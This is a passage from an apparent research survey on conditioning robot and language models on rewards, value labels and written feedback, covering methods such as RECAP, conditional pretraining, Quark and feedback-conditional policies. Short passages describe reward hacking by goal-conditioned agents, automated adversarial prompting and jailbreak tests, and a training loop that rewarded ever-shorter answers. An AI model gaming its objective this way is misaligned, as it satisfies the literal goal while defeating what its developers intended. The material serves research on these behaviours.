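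Amin and colleagues had this problem with their robots, where high values of w pushed the actions towards the edge of the learned range and made the movements too aggressive. Guidance also acts only on the part of the model that generates movements, not the part that chooses the next sub-task in words. They therefore controlled the size of the improvement mainly through the threshold for a positive label. They used w = 1 by default and values between 1.5 and 2.5 where stronger guidance was useful.

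### Replications and rivals in 2026

In a small independent test, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026, *RePO-VLA*) reproduced the offline part of RECAP on π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. They compared it with their own method on two tasks, pouring water and folding a towel. In half of the trials, a person disturbed the robot, for example by moving an object or making the robot lose its grip.

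Their method also conditions on a value, but obtains the labels differently. A network measures how closely a video of the robot resembles successful runs of the same task. Successful episodes and recoveries from mistakes get a label of 1, and the actions that led into a mistake get 0. In an episode that never recovers, the label starts from the network's estimate of progress and shrinks towards zero by the end, so the model can still learn from a good beginning. At run time, the value is always set to 1.

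With 100 recovery episodes per task, the RECAP reproduction succeeded in 75% of undisturbed trials and 60% of disturbed ones. RePO-VLA succeeded in 70% and 65%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the methods differ by one trial in each condition and are effectively tied. The original model, trained only on successful demonstrations, succeeded in 35% and 20%. The gain supports RECAP, but part of it may come from the additional data.

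Another comparison isolated the effect of the value labels. With the same towel-folding data and training, a model without the labels succeeded in 2 of 10 disturbed trials, and a model with them succeeded in 7 of 10. A separate test changed only the value requested from a trained model. The model folded the towel in 22 of 30 trials when the requested value was 1 and in 14 of 30 when it was 0. The labels can therefore improve performance, but they don't control it precisely, since the model still succeeded almost half the time when the worst behaviour was requested.

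The paper's headline result, a rise from 20% to 75% in disturbed trials, comes from these two tasks with 200 recovery episodes each. Across all four real-world tasks, with 50 recovery episodes each, the rise was from 20% to 30%. With that amount of data, the value-conditioned model did worse than the first-stage checkpoint, which was trained without value labels and reached 37.5%. Liufu and colleagues conclude that the value labels need enough examples of failure and recovery to be useful.

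A robot also learns less from practice if it keeps doing the same thing. Amin and colleagues describe their exploration as largely greedy, since it relies on random variation in the policy and on human intervention to find new solutions. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in simulation with a different reinforcement learning method, and found that the robot's attempts became more alike as training went on, while its performance levelled off too early. Training on the most varied 512 of 1,024 attempts worked as well as training on all of them, and much better than training on 512 ordinary ones.

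Their remedy is to condition on how the task is done rather than how well. They group demonstrations by style of behaviour, give each group its own token, and use different tokens during practice. A second network learns from the practice rewards which token suits each starting situation. In real-world tests with only 20 attempts per task in each round, this raised the average success rate by about six percentage points over a similar procedure without the tokens. Each success rate came from 20 trials, so the evidence for an improvement on any single task is weak.

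### Goals taken from video

All these robot systems need recorded actions, which are scarcer than ordinary video. *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes a way to do most of the training without recorded actions. It comes from Pantograph, a robotics company that uses the building game Minecraft as a testing ground. Pantograph's largest model has 4 billion parameters. Alex, one of the company's founders, wrote on the forum Hacker News that training used about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video.

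The method relabels recordings with goals, as Ghosh and colleagues did, but uses a later frame of the same video as the goal. A clip of someone building a wall becomes an example of how to reach a screen that shows the finished wall. From such clips, a network can learn a value function, which here is roughly the chance that the goal frame will appear later in the episode. It can also learn which frame is likely to come next for a player pursuing that goal. Neither requires knowing which keys the player pressed. The model then learns to act from a smaller dataset with recorded actions.

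A value function is usually defined for one policy, but internet videos show players of every skill level. Pantograph has the network infer a player's skill from the earlier part of the video, much as a Decision Transformer may do with its history. Here too, the value function is central because an accurate one makes learning to act much easier.

A user sets a goal by giving the model an image, and the model needs no further training for that goal. Pantograph reports that the model can fight monsters, find objects, get through obstacle courses and build requested structures, including in surroundings unlike those it trained on. Alex described it as much less consistent than conventional scripted game characters, but capable of more varied behaviour.

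Pantograph's account also discusses reward hacking, where an agent meets the literal terms of its objective in a way nobody intended. Image goals leave room for this, as do return targets. An image goal specifies only what should be on the screen, so an agent given a picture of a wall as its goal could build a wall or walk up to a similar one that already exists.

General-purpose language models have reached goals that take much longer in the same game. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents in a newly generated world and told them only to defeat the dragon at the end of the game. The agents divided up the work themselves, wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters, died 605 times and succeeded after 27 hours. They acted through a software library that carries out commands in the game, whereas Pantograph trained its model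 on what players see on the screen. Pantograph's approach is therefore more relevant to robots, which have to act on camera images in real time, but the agents that planned in language and code are far better at pursuing a distant goal.

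## Language-model experiments: labelling text during pretraining

A language model can learn from rated text much as a robot learns from rated episodes. The text so far is the state, each new token is an action, and the finished text is the trajectory. A scorer, such as a reward model, rates each text, and a token placed before the text indicates its rating. At run time, the user prompts the model with the token for a high rating, and the model generates the text that follows. Researchers call this method *conditional training*.

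The method suits text well because a text cannot get a high rating by luck, although the scorer may misjudge it. Acceptable text is also common, so the model sees many examples of what the user will request. The experiments below apply labels during *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers usually introduce human preferences only during *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that follows. Korbak's thesis extends the Bayesian interpretation of RLHF to labelled pretraining, treating it as another way to condition a model on human preferences.

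### The 2023 experiment

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, on 3.32 billion tokens each. They chose three faults that a program can detect:

- *Toxicity.* A classifier called Detoxify estimates the probability that a text is offensive.
- *Personal information.* A detector counts items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers.
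- *Code style.* A checker counts violations of PEP8, the style guide for the programming language Python.

Conditional training put a "good" or "bad" token before every sentence, or before every line of code. This worked much better than one label per document. For toxicity, a sentence counted as good only if the classifier's probability of toxicity was at most 0.00056. For the other two tasks, a single detected fault made a sentence or line bad. Each token describes only the sentence or line that follows, so it is closer to a reward than to a return-to-go. Leaving 1% of sentences unlabelled slightly improved the model's general ability. At run time, generation started with the good token, and the bad token was blocked.

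They compared this with ordinary pretraining and four other ways of using the same scores. The table includes average results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after further training for each test.

| Method | What it does with low-scoring text | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Treats it like any other text | 72.1 | 72.1 |
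| Conditional training | Adds the bad token | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Removes whole documents | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | Makes its words less probable | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Reduces its weight, using a learned value estimate | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Reduces its weight | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models went through their remaining documents more than once.

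Conditional training cut the average toxicity of unprompted samples from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering produced cleaner code style. With both methods, scores were still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered them further.

The two weighting methods reduced the faults only slightly. For toxicity, this may be because reward-weighted regression still trains the model to imitate toxic sentences. With the setting that Korbak and colleagues selected, it multiplies the loss on a sentence by exp(−p), where p is the sentence's probability of being toxic, so even a sentence with p = 1 keeps a weight of 0.37.

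They also measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional training offered the best trade-off between clean output and closeness to GPT-3, while filtering increased the distance most on two of the three tasks. This measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was, so tests of skill are more informative. Conditional training slightly beat ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage, and the two were within a point on GLUE. On programming problems, it did worse than ordinary pretraining. When the models had 100 attempts per problem, only filtering caught up with ordinary pretraining. Conditional training also made the output somewhat less varied.

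### Prompts designed to bring out the fault

Korbak and colleagues then had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts likely to elicit each fault. Over ten rounds, a program scored the replies and gave InstructGPT the successful prompts as examples for the next round. On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's average score stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. But scores rose for every method and showed no sign of levelling off.

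The conditional model's results are less favourable on the worst prompts. On toxicity, the most effective prompt produced an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the conditional one. On personal information, the conditional model did worse, scoring 0.058 against the ordinary model's 0.036. The prompt responsible was a numbered list of email addresses. Such a list makes another address very likely, and the good token in front evidently did not outweigh that effect.

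### Labels throughout, or only at the end

The same team tested whether labels work as well when they are introduced late in training. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used labelled text for the rest. On personal information, the final scores were 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the last half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. The fully labelled model also took ten rounds of adversarial prompts to reach a score that a late-labelled one reached after one round.

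The models with late labels were trained on fewer labels in total, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Adding two new tokens to a trained model also disrupts it for about 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. Korbak and colleagues tried RLHF too but left it out because their results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that labelling beats well-tuned RLHF.

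### Labelling or deleting

With unlimited data and perfect training, labelling and filtering should produce models that behave roughly alike, as should the Decision Transformer and filtered cloning. With limited data, labelling has an advantage because the model can still learn grammar, facts and vocabulary from bad text. Sentence-level labels also give the model examples of good sentences following bad ones. A model trained on filtered text sees few such examples, so a prompt full of insults may be unlike its training data.

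Later work gives this argument some support. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models trained on more toxic text form a clearer internal representation of toxicity. They are more toxic at first but easier to correct, although too much toxic text can reverse the benefit. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that, after fine-tuning, a model trained only on the safest web text complied with harmful requests more often than one trained on everything (43.8% against 38.8%).

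Filtering also has advantages. It did best on code in 2023, perhaps because a Python file tends to keep one style throughout and so can sensibly be removed whole. Filtering can also keep knowledge out of a model, whereas labelled text still teaches the model knowledge that another prompt could elicit. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. In their largest models, token filtering slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000 in compute. They could still align these models on medical topics, which counts against the idea that a model must see bad text to handle it well.

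In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) address the separate matter of filtering for quality, and question whether it is necessary when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They did not find large amounts of actively harmful text, such as falsehoods that look just like good writing, in the web collection they studied.

### Labels in larger models

Google used control tokens for toxicity in PaLM 2, its main language model in 2023. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), labelling only a fraction of the documents drastically reduced toxicity. But *Dolma* (2024) notes that Google published too little detail about the method for others to reproduce it.

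Other researchers have used labels to make models more capable. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the address of the source website before each document. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. Replacing each address with a random string worked equally well, so the benefit comes from grouping related documents, not from what the address means. The last 10% of training had no labels. Without this phase, the model scored an average of 50.3 when used without labels, compared with 55.7 for a model pretrained in the ordinary way.

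The evidence on quality labels seems to conflict. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores did not. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that finer-grained quality scores did speed up training, but scores with only three levels did not. With the finer scores, 60 billion tokens of training matched 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported large gains from just five levels in *Introspective X Training*. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens and labelled only the mathematics and code. Labelling raised the average benchmark score from 43.1 to 48.7 and the score on school mathematics problems from 35.8 to 50.2.

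Much of the conflict may come from how the teams tested their models. Fan and colleagues left the label empty at test time, so they measured whether labels help a model learn. Cui and colleagues put quality labels in the test prompts, and when they left the label out, the advantage over ordinary training almost disappeared. This is expected with return-conditioning, because the model has learnt to produce text at several levels of quality and needs a label to indicate which one the user wants.

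Cui and colleagues also applied labels to a 12-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 12 or 18 trillion tokens, and its mathematics and coding scores still improved. When they kept the labels during fine-tuning, the gains were only about one or two points. They attribute this to the careful selection of fine-tuning data, which leaves less difference in quality for labels to mark.

### After fine-tuning

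A label that reduces harm in a pretrained model is of little use if later training undoes the effect. Maini and colleagues tested whether the effect survives later training, using 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on a 600-billion-token mixture. They inserted a warning token at 5% of positions in unsafe passages. At run time, the model extends several candidate replies, and a program discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning token. The model therefore predicts the warning token, whereas Korbak and colleagues' good token is given to the model as input.

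After ordinary fine-tuning for chat and safety, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared only after a further round of fine-tuning on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest web text only | 43.8% |
| Adding unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
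| Adding examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education | 20.0% |
| Adding warning tokens and the search that uses them | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues contrast the final 8% with about 30% for an ordinary model, for which the warning token was introduced only in fine-tuning. That model was also trained without the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of introducing the token earlier. The drop from 20% to 8% is a better estimate of the combined effect of the tokens and the search.

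The best time to start these interventions can depend on how the model generates text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of data, but trained on safe text alone until the rest was introduced, either at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. With the search, models that had warning tokens from the start were the safest after the mathematics fine-tuning. With ordinary sampling, waiting until 20% gave the best result. Models pretrained only on safe text were the least safe straight after pretraining.

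A written comment can carry more information than a token. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short first-person reflections, written by a language model according to a set of principles, into about 10% of documents. Each reflection followed a marker for the assistant's voice. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, and all models received the same fine-tuning. Models trained with reflections from the start followed the principles better and made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models trained with them only near the end. The gap on the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points in the smaller training runs and about 19 in the larger ones. Adding reflections only near the end was enough to improve resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The benefits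 shrank when the fine-tuning examples did not match the voice from pretraining.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a similarly lasting effect without labels. In models with 6.9 billion parameters, adding documents about well-behaved AI cut a misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

The tests by Maini, Sam, Minder and their colleagues all used supervised fine-tuning. They don't show how well these effects would survive prolonged reinforcement learning, which puts direct pressure on a model to change its behaviour.

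### Hundreds of labels in a separate channel

Labelling text with a good or bad token requires developers to choose one scale before training starts. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this token with 844 labels for topics, styles and other features of text. The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. For each passage, the paper's 3-billion-parameter model receives a short list of features that are present and features that are absent.

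In Castillo and colleagues' model, the labels enter through a separate network that the text cannot alter. In Korbak and colleagues' models, the label and the prompt share one sequence, so a list of email addresses in the prompt can compete with the good token. At run time, Castillo and colleagues' model predicts the labels for its next passage, and the user can shift them towards a chosen concept.

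To test this control, an attacking program added text to the user's request to make the chosen concept disappear from the reply. The labelled model kept 92% of its score for expressing the concept, while two ordinary models that received the concept as a written instruction kept 26% and 19%. Those two models had very different training. A fairer comparison is with a model of similar size that Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned to follow the same kind of request, which kept 85% with written instructions and 73% with a list of labels. A stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, defeated the labelled model on 2 of 37 concepts, compared with 21 of 47 and 11 of 33 for the fine-tuned versions. A smaller experiment, with matched models of about 400 million parameters, also favoured the separate channel.

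The labelled model scored 35.0% on a broad test of knowledge, while the fine-tuned comparison model scored 38.6%. Castillo and colleagues attribute this gap to repeating the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times, which they did partly to limit the compute needed for labelling. Labelling took 5–10% of their compute, and they estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much compute as the training itself. The channel also gives little protection against an attacker who can change the model's internal activity directly.

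### What the scorers can detect

Korbak and colleagues used the same programs to label the training text and to judge the results, which hides some of the programs' mistakes. Suppose 2% of sentences are offensive, and the classifier passes every harmless sentence and one in twenty offensive ones. About 0.1% of the sentences marked good are then offensive, and a model that imitates them perfectly will produce offensive sentences at the same rate. The same classifier would pass all of that model's output, so the measured rate would be zero.

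A second scorer would catch some of these errors. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) had already used separate classifiers for filtering and testing. Gao and colleagues' experiment also offers a partial check, because its labels were web addresses and did not depend on the toxicity classifier. Prompting with Wikipedia's address still made toxic output several times rarer than in ordinary use. Some of that effect comes from the prompt itself, since the address also reduced toxicity in an ordinary model, though by a smaller amount.

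The faults in the 2023 experiment are also unusually easy to score. A classifier can usually recognise an insult from one sentence, and a style checker can find faults from the code alone. Judging whether a statement is false may require facts that appear nowhere in the text, and judging whether an assistant is deceiving its user may require knowing what it was trying to do. Scorers will make more mistakes on falsehood and deception, and each bad passage they mark as good trains the model to associate the good token with bad text.

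## Language-model experiments: fine-tuning on rewards and written feedback

Conditional training can also happen during fine-tuning. The model already writes fluently by then, so it can generate the text that gets labelled. The label can be one of five tokens, a number or a written review.

These methods are alternatives to RLHF, which often uses PPO, and to two related methods, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) and *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). DPO trains on pairs of replies without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. GRPO samples several replies to the same prompt and bases each reply's advantage on how its score compares with the group's average, so it does not need PPO's value network.

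### Five levels of reward

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea behind the Decision Transformer to fine-tuning, in a repeated loop. The model generates replies to a set of prompts, a scorer rates them, and the program sorts all the replies collected so far by score into five equal groups, each with its own token. The model trains on replies from all five groups, with the group's token added to the prompt, and then generates the next batch using the top token. As better replies arrive, older ones drop to lower groups, so the top token comes to stand for higher scores.

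For a reply y in group k to a prompt x, the loss is

−log p(y | x, r_k) + β · Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p),

where r_k is the group's token, p₀ is the original model, p is the model in training, and the sum runs over the positions in the reply. The two models appear in the opposite order from the penalty in RLHF. This version mainly punishes the new model for ruling out words that the original would have used.

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on GPT-2 Large with prompts that tend to produce toxic continuations. Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, supplied the reward. They sampled 25 continuations per prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score, which averaged 0.527 for the original model, 0.218 after PPO and 0.196 after Quark. Quark's text also stayed closer than PPO's to what a larger language model would predict.

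The same scorer rated the training data and the results, so the human comparisons are a useful check. On prompts like those in training, people judged Quark's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. On unfamiliar story prompts, the figures were 15% for Quark and 8% for PPO. The two methods were close on toxicity, but people more often judged Quark's text more fluent.

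### A score in the prompt

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced Conditional Alignment, which uses neither the loop nor the groups and trains once on a fixed set of about 100,000 replies. A reward model scores each reply, and the method rescales the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each training example consists of the user's instruction, a marker with the score, and the reply. The loss is the usual negative log-probability of the reply's tokens, each given everything before it.

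Most training scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but Hu and colleagues found that the model worked better when they asked for a score of 5.0 at run time. When they asked for −5.0, it answered a question about time management with a garbled instruction to write Python code.

GPT-4 scored two 8-billion-parameter models on 160 questions, giving the Conditional Alignment model an average of 7.06 out of 10 and the PPO model 7.02. Conditional Alignment took 65 hours of GPU time and PPO took 730, though Hu and colleagues had done little to speed up their PPO system. Training only on replies with above-average scores gave 6.05, below the starting model's 6.45. Labelling replies with their scores therefore worked better here than filtering replies by score, whereas filtered cloning had matched the Decision Transformer on walking robots.

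These ratings measure helpfulness rather than truth. Hu and colleagues also had people rank the answers, but told them to judge content, clarity and tone, not truthfulness. In one published example, the question was how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute. The conditioned model gave 200 million, citing a report by a United Nations agency. The PPO model gave 70 billion a day, or about 49 million a minute. GPT-4 gave the first answer 9, praising its detail, and the second 7, without establishing which figure was right.

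### Several attributes at once

A single score cannot distinguish a short, correct reply from a long, friendly one. SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore conditions on several attributes. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a version in which a 13-billion-parameter model learns from human ratings to predict nine labels for a reply, such as helpfulness. It then labels the training set, and a 70-billion-parameter model learns to generate replies from a prompt and a list of attribute values. The loss is again the ordinary prediction loss on the reply.

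With five possible values for each of nine labels, there are almost two million combinations, so the model has to generalise to most requests from combinations it has seen. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method also does nothing explicit to make replies match the requested values. Its revised version, SteerLM 2.0, uses Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a reply y given a prompt x and attributes a is

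P(y | x, a) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x).

A model that predicts attributes provides the first factor on the right-hand side. The method samples several replies from the original SteerLM model and trains the new model to reduce the KL divergence between its probabilities and the ideal ones. Like Q-Align DT on walking robots, it addresses weak control by involving a learned scorer more closely in training.

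### Good and bad answers side by side

In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) train a language model on comparisons between answers. A typical example contains a question, the word "Bad" followed by a poor answer, and the word "Good" followed by a better one. The model therefore learns to predict the better answer from a context that includes the poor one. The loss excludes the feedback words. Because the two answers are often similar, the model could do well by copying, so the researchers randomly hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. At run time, the user supplies only the question and the word "Good".

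Liu and colleagues hired 75 people to compare summaries. On average, these raters preferred Chain of Hindsight to PPO-based RLHF in 45.3% of comparisons and RLHF in 30.8%, with ties in the rest. This 14.5-point lead was close to Chain of Hindsight's leads over ordinary supervised fine-tuning (15.8 points) and fine-tuning with a simple feedback label (12.7 points), which suggests that the RLHF model was hardly better than the supervised ones. Liu and colleagues did tune PPO, but beating a PPO model that had gained so little is weak evidence against RLHF in general.

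### Labels in ordinary words

A language model has to learn the meaning of a new token through training. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) kept Quark's loop but replaced its tokens with phrases whose meaning the model had already learned, ranging from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". Their method, ALT, places the phrase before the prompt. ALT's loss has the same two parts as Quark's, plus a term that encourages varied output.

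On Quark's toxicity test, ALT scored 0.082. Abadal Lloret and colleagues describe this as 62% lower than PPO, but the PPO figure came from an older version of the Perspective API. When they rescored the same trained Quark model with the current version, its toxicity score fell from 0.196 to 0.148. The fair comparison is with Quark's new score, and ALT's is 45% lower.

The ALT experiments also trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise forum posts, using quality labels from "Excellent" to "Horrible". GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's half the time, and Quark's to PPO's 36% of the time. ALT's summaries were about a third shorter than PPO's. The paper reports that ALT matched PPO with about 20% of the training samples, but this figure counts prompts, not summaries. The model wrote 96 summaries per prompt, nearly two million over ten rounds, and trained on about a tenth of them.

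For this task, it was crucial to sort each post's summaries separately. If some posts are easier to summarise than others, sorting all the summaries together probably makes the label reflect the post as much as the summary.

In a third experiment, GPT-3.5 sorted a chatbot's replies into four categories, and Abadal Lloret and colleagues wrote each category either as a phrase, such as "Harmless and very helpful", or as a string of scores in the style of SteerLM. Fine-tuning on phrases raised the share of harmless and very helpful replies, whereas the model fine-tuned on scores became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer. Castillo and colleagues' fine-tuned models also did better with written instructions than with lists in SteerLM's format.

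However, training on longer, free-form comments that GPT-3.5 wrote about the summaries did not improve the model. GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary, and Abadal Lloret and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency left the model with no reliable signal.

### Asking for at least a given score

A user who wants the best available reply has no reason to ask for an exact level of quality. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, therefore turn each label into a minimum. A reply in the fourth of five groups becomes an example of reaching the fourth threshold and also every lower one. Upside-down reinforcement learning had already used "more than this much" commands, as they acknowledge. They write the goal as a sentence, for example one that asks for a non-toxicity score above 0.80 and explains that scores run from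 0 to 1. With this goal g in the prompt, the loss for each reply is

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, g, earlier tokens).

Li and colleagues use a fixed dataset and keep only the score thresholds above the median. With five equal groups, these are the 60th and 80th percentiles. A reply in the top fifth exceeds both thresholds and appears twice in training, a reply in the next fifth appears once, and the remaining 60% are excluded. The method is therefore close to filtered cloning, with an added label that distinguishes good replies from very good ones.

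The label does contribute something. On a programming benchmark that also measures how efficiently the code runs, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways:

| Training | Programs that pass the tests | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Best quarter of programs, no goals | 72.3% | 0.563 |
| The same repeated examples as the new method, no goals | 72.7% | 0.598 |
| Exact groups, as tokens | 71.8% | 0.650 |
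| Exact groups, in words | 73.1% | 0.662 |
| Minimum goals, as tokens | 76.4% | 0.676 |
| Minimum goals, in words | 77.7% | 0.714 |

The theory does not obviously explain this improvement. "At least as good as the bottom of the top fifth" and "in the top fifth" describe the same replies, so a perfectly trained model would respond identically to both requests. Li and colleagues also prove that, on the training prompts, imitation moves the model's average quality towards that of the examples for that goal, with a bound of the same form as Russo's. Any advantage of minimum goals must therefore come from how an imperfect network generalises, especially to new prompts. Li and colleagues accept this and rely on the experiments for their evidence.

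Replacing the exact groups with raw scores cut the pass rate from 71.8% to 61.4%, which suggests that Conditional Alignment's precise numbers would work poorly with only 20,000 examples. Asking for slightly more than the highest threshold in training helped a little, but asking for much more worsened the results, as with a Decision Transformer.

### Written reviews

A numerical score may not show why a reply is good or bad. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two replies that might both score 0.8, one correct but redundant and the other compact but full of typos. The paper's *feedback-conditional policy* (FCP) uses the whole review as the label instead. Each training example contains the review between two special markers, then the question, then the answer, and the usual loss is applied to the answer.

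If training were perfect, this would give the conditioned policy, with a review in place of a return. KL-penalised reinforcement learning could target the same policy by using the log-probability of the review as its reward, but it would need the probability of each review. Luo and colleagues instead train on pairs of answers and reviews, which requires only samples.

In the offline stage, a 7-billion-parameter model writes eight answers to each problem in a large mathematics collection. Luo and colleagues drop the problems where all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, and keep one right and one wrong answer to each of the others. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then reviews the kept answers. The 7-billion-parameter model trains on every review, including the negative ones.

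In the online stage, the program picks a favourable review from the collection, and the model writes answers conditioned on that review. GPT-5-nano then reviews the answers, and the model trains on them paired with these new reviews. If an answer is criticised instead of praised, the model therefore learns to associate it with the criticism. The Online Decision Transformer similarly relabels its own episodes with the returns they actually achieved.

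Luo and colleagues compared this with GRPO, using scores that GPT-5-nano gave alongside its reviews. They also tested filtered fine-tuning, which trains only on correct answers.

| Training | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| FCP, offline stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
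| Filtered fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The offline stage produced only a small gain in mathematics, far short of what exact conditioning would achieve. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, a wrong answer never gets a fully positive review, so conditioning exactly on such a review would remove every wrong answer on problems that the original model sometimes solves. To do this while writing one token at a time, the model would have to predict early on which lines of reasoning will end correctly. Learning to predict this is most of the difficulty of mathematics, and putting a label in the prompt does not provide that ability.

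FCP's final result matches GRPO's but does not clearly beat it. FCP's lead in mathematics is 0.3 points, and on one of the five tests, the 2025 AIME competition, GRPO led 13.3 to 7.5. FCP's score also depends on its settings. Luo and colleagues' default online set-up reached 35.3, and the reported 38.7 came from a version with larger batches and four updates per batch.

The method also relied on checkable answers in these experiments. Luo and colleagues selected the offline examples by correctness, and GPT-5-nano saw the reference answer when it wrote its reviews. They trained the GRPO model on GPT-5-nano's overall scores rather than on a program's check of the final answer, which is usually possible in mathematics. The comparison therefore shows that a judge's written reviews can work as well as the same judge's scores.

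The requested reviews do control the model's answers. On one mathematics test, the offline model got 68.5% right when the requested review was fully positive and 17.1% when it was fully negative. Requesting a review that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%. Requesting reviews that praised conciseness made training unstable, because the model wrote shorter answers, received praise for brevity and learnt to write even shorter ones. Luo and colleagues had to remove such reviews from the requests.

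### Fixed data and fresh samples

Conditioning and reward maximisation give similar results when both use fresh samples. Li and colleagues ran PPO and Quark on the same model as their own method, which uses fixed data:

| Method | Fresh samples? | Highest toxicity of five replies | Programs that pass | Efficiency score | Training hours (toxicity, code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 0.102 | 82.6% | 0.719 | 12.9, 24.5 |
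| Quark | Yes | 0.107 | 81.3% | 0.730 | 11.1, 20.8 |
| Minimum goals in words | No | 0.115 | 77.7% | 0.714 | 8.1, 12.4 |
| Best quarter only | No | 0.139 | 72.3% | 0.563 | 7.6, 11.6 |

PPO and Quark score within about a point of each other on every quality measure, and both beat the methods that train on fixed data. The feedback-conditional policy also benefited from online training, which added ten points in mathematics and brought it level with GRPO. Conditional Alignment is the main exception because it tied with PPO despite training on fixed data, although its test measured how helpful the answers looked.

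Generating fresh samples also removes most of the savings in computation. Conditional Alignment used one-eleventh as much computation as PPO, largely because it did not generate replies during training. Quark does generate them, and it was only about 15% faster than PPO in Li and colleagues' tests.

The evidence against DPO is less clear. On the programming task, the model trained with DPO passed 67.5% of the tests, fewer than the model trained with simple filtered fine-tuning. But Li and colleagues chose the DPO training pairs for the largest difference in running time, which may have led the model to favour speed over correctness. In ALT's chatbot experiment, the conditioned model only approached DPO's overall results. Conditioning has a clearer advantage when each example comes with a single rating, as in a shop's record of customers' ratings of their purchases. DPO then needs a second,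 worse item for each customer, and an item chosen at random may be one the customer would have liked.

### Why reward maximisation prevailed

Reward maximisation is the dominant approach in published work. Luo and colleagues call it the prevailing standard for both alignment and reasoning. They write that the success of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, led to a series of related reinforcement learning algorithms, which researchers then extended from mathematics to programming and tool-using agents. Li and colleagues likewise write that many pipelines use PPO or GRPO to go beyond imitation. Even *HelpSteer2*, which develops SteerLM, reports training a model with PPO. These papers show the trend in published methods, but not exactly how any closed model was trained.

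One reason is that numbers are easy to collect and use at scale. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that learn from language and arranges them by how much of the original feedback they keep. Reducing a judgement to a number discards the explanation, but Tayal and colleagues conclude that this loss is increasingly justified because language models can now produce such judgements in bulk.

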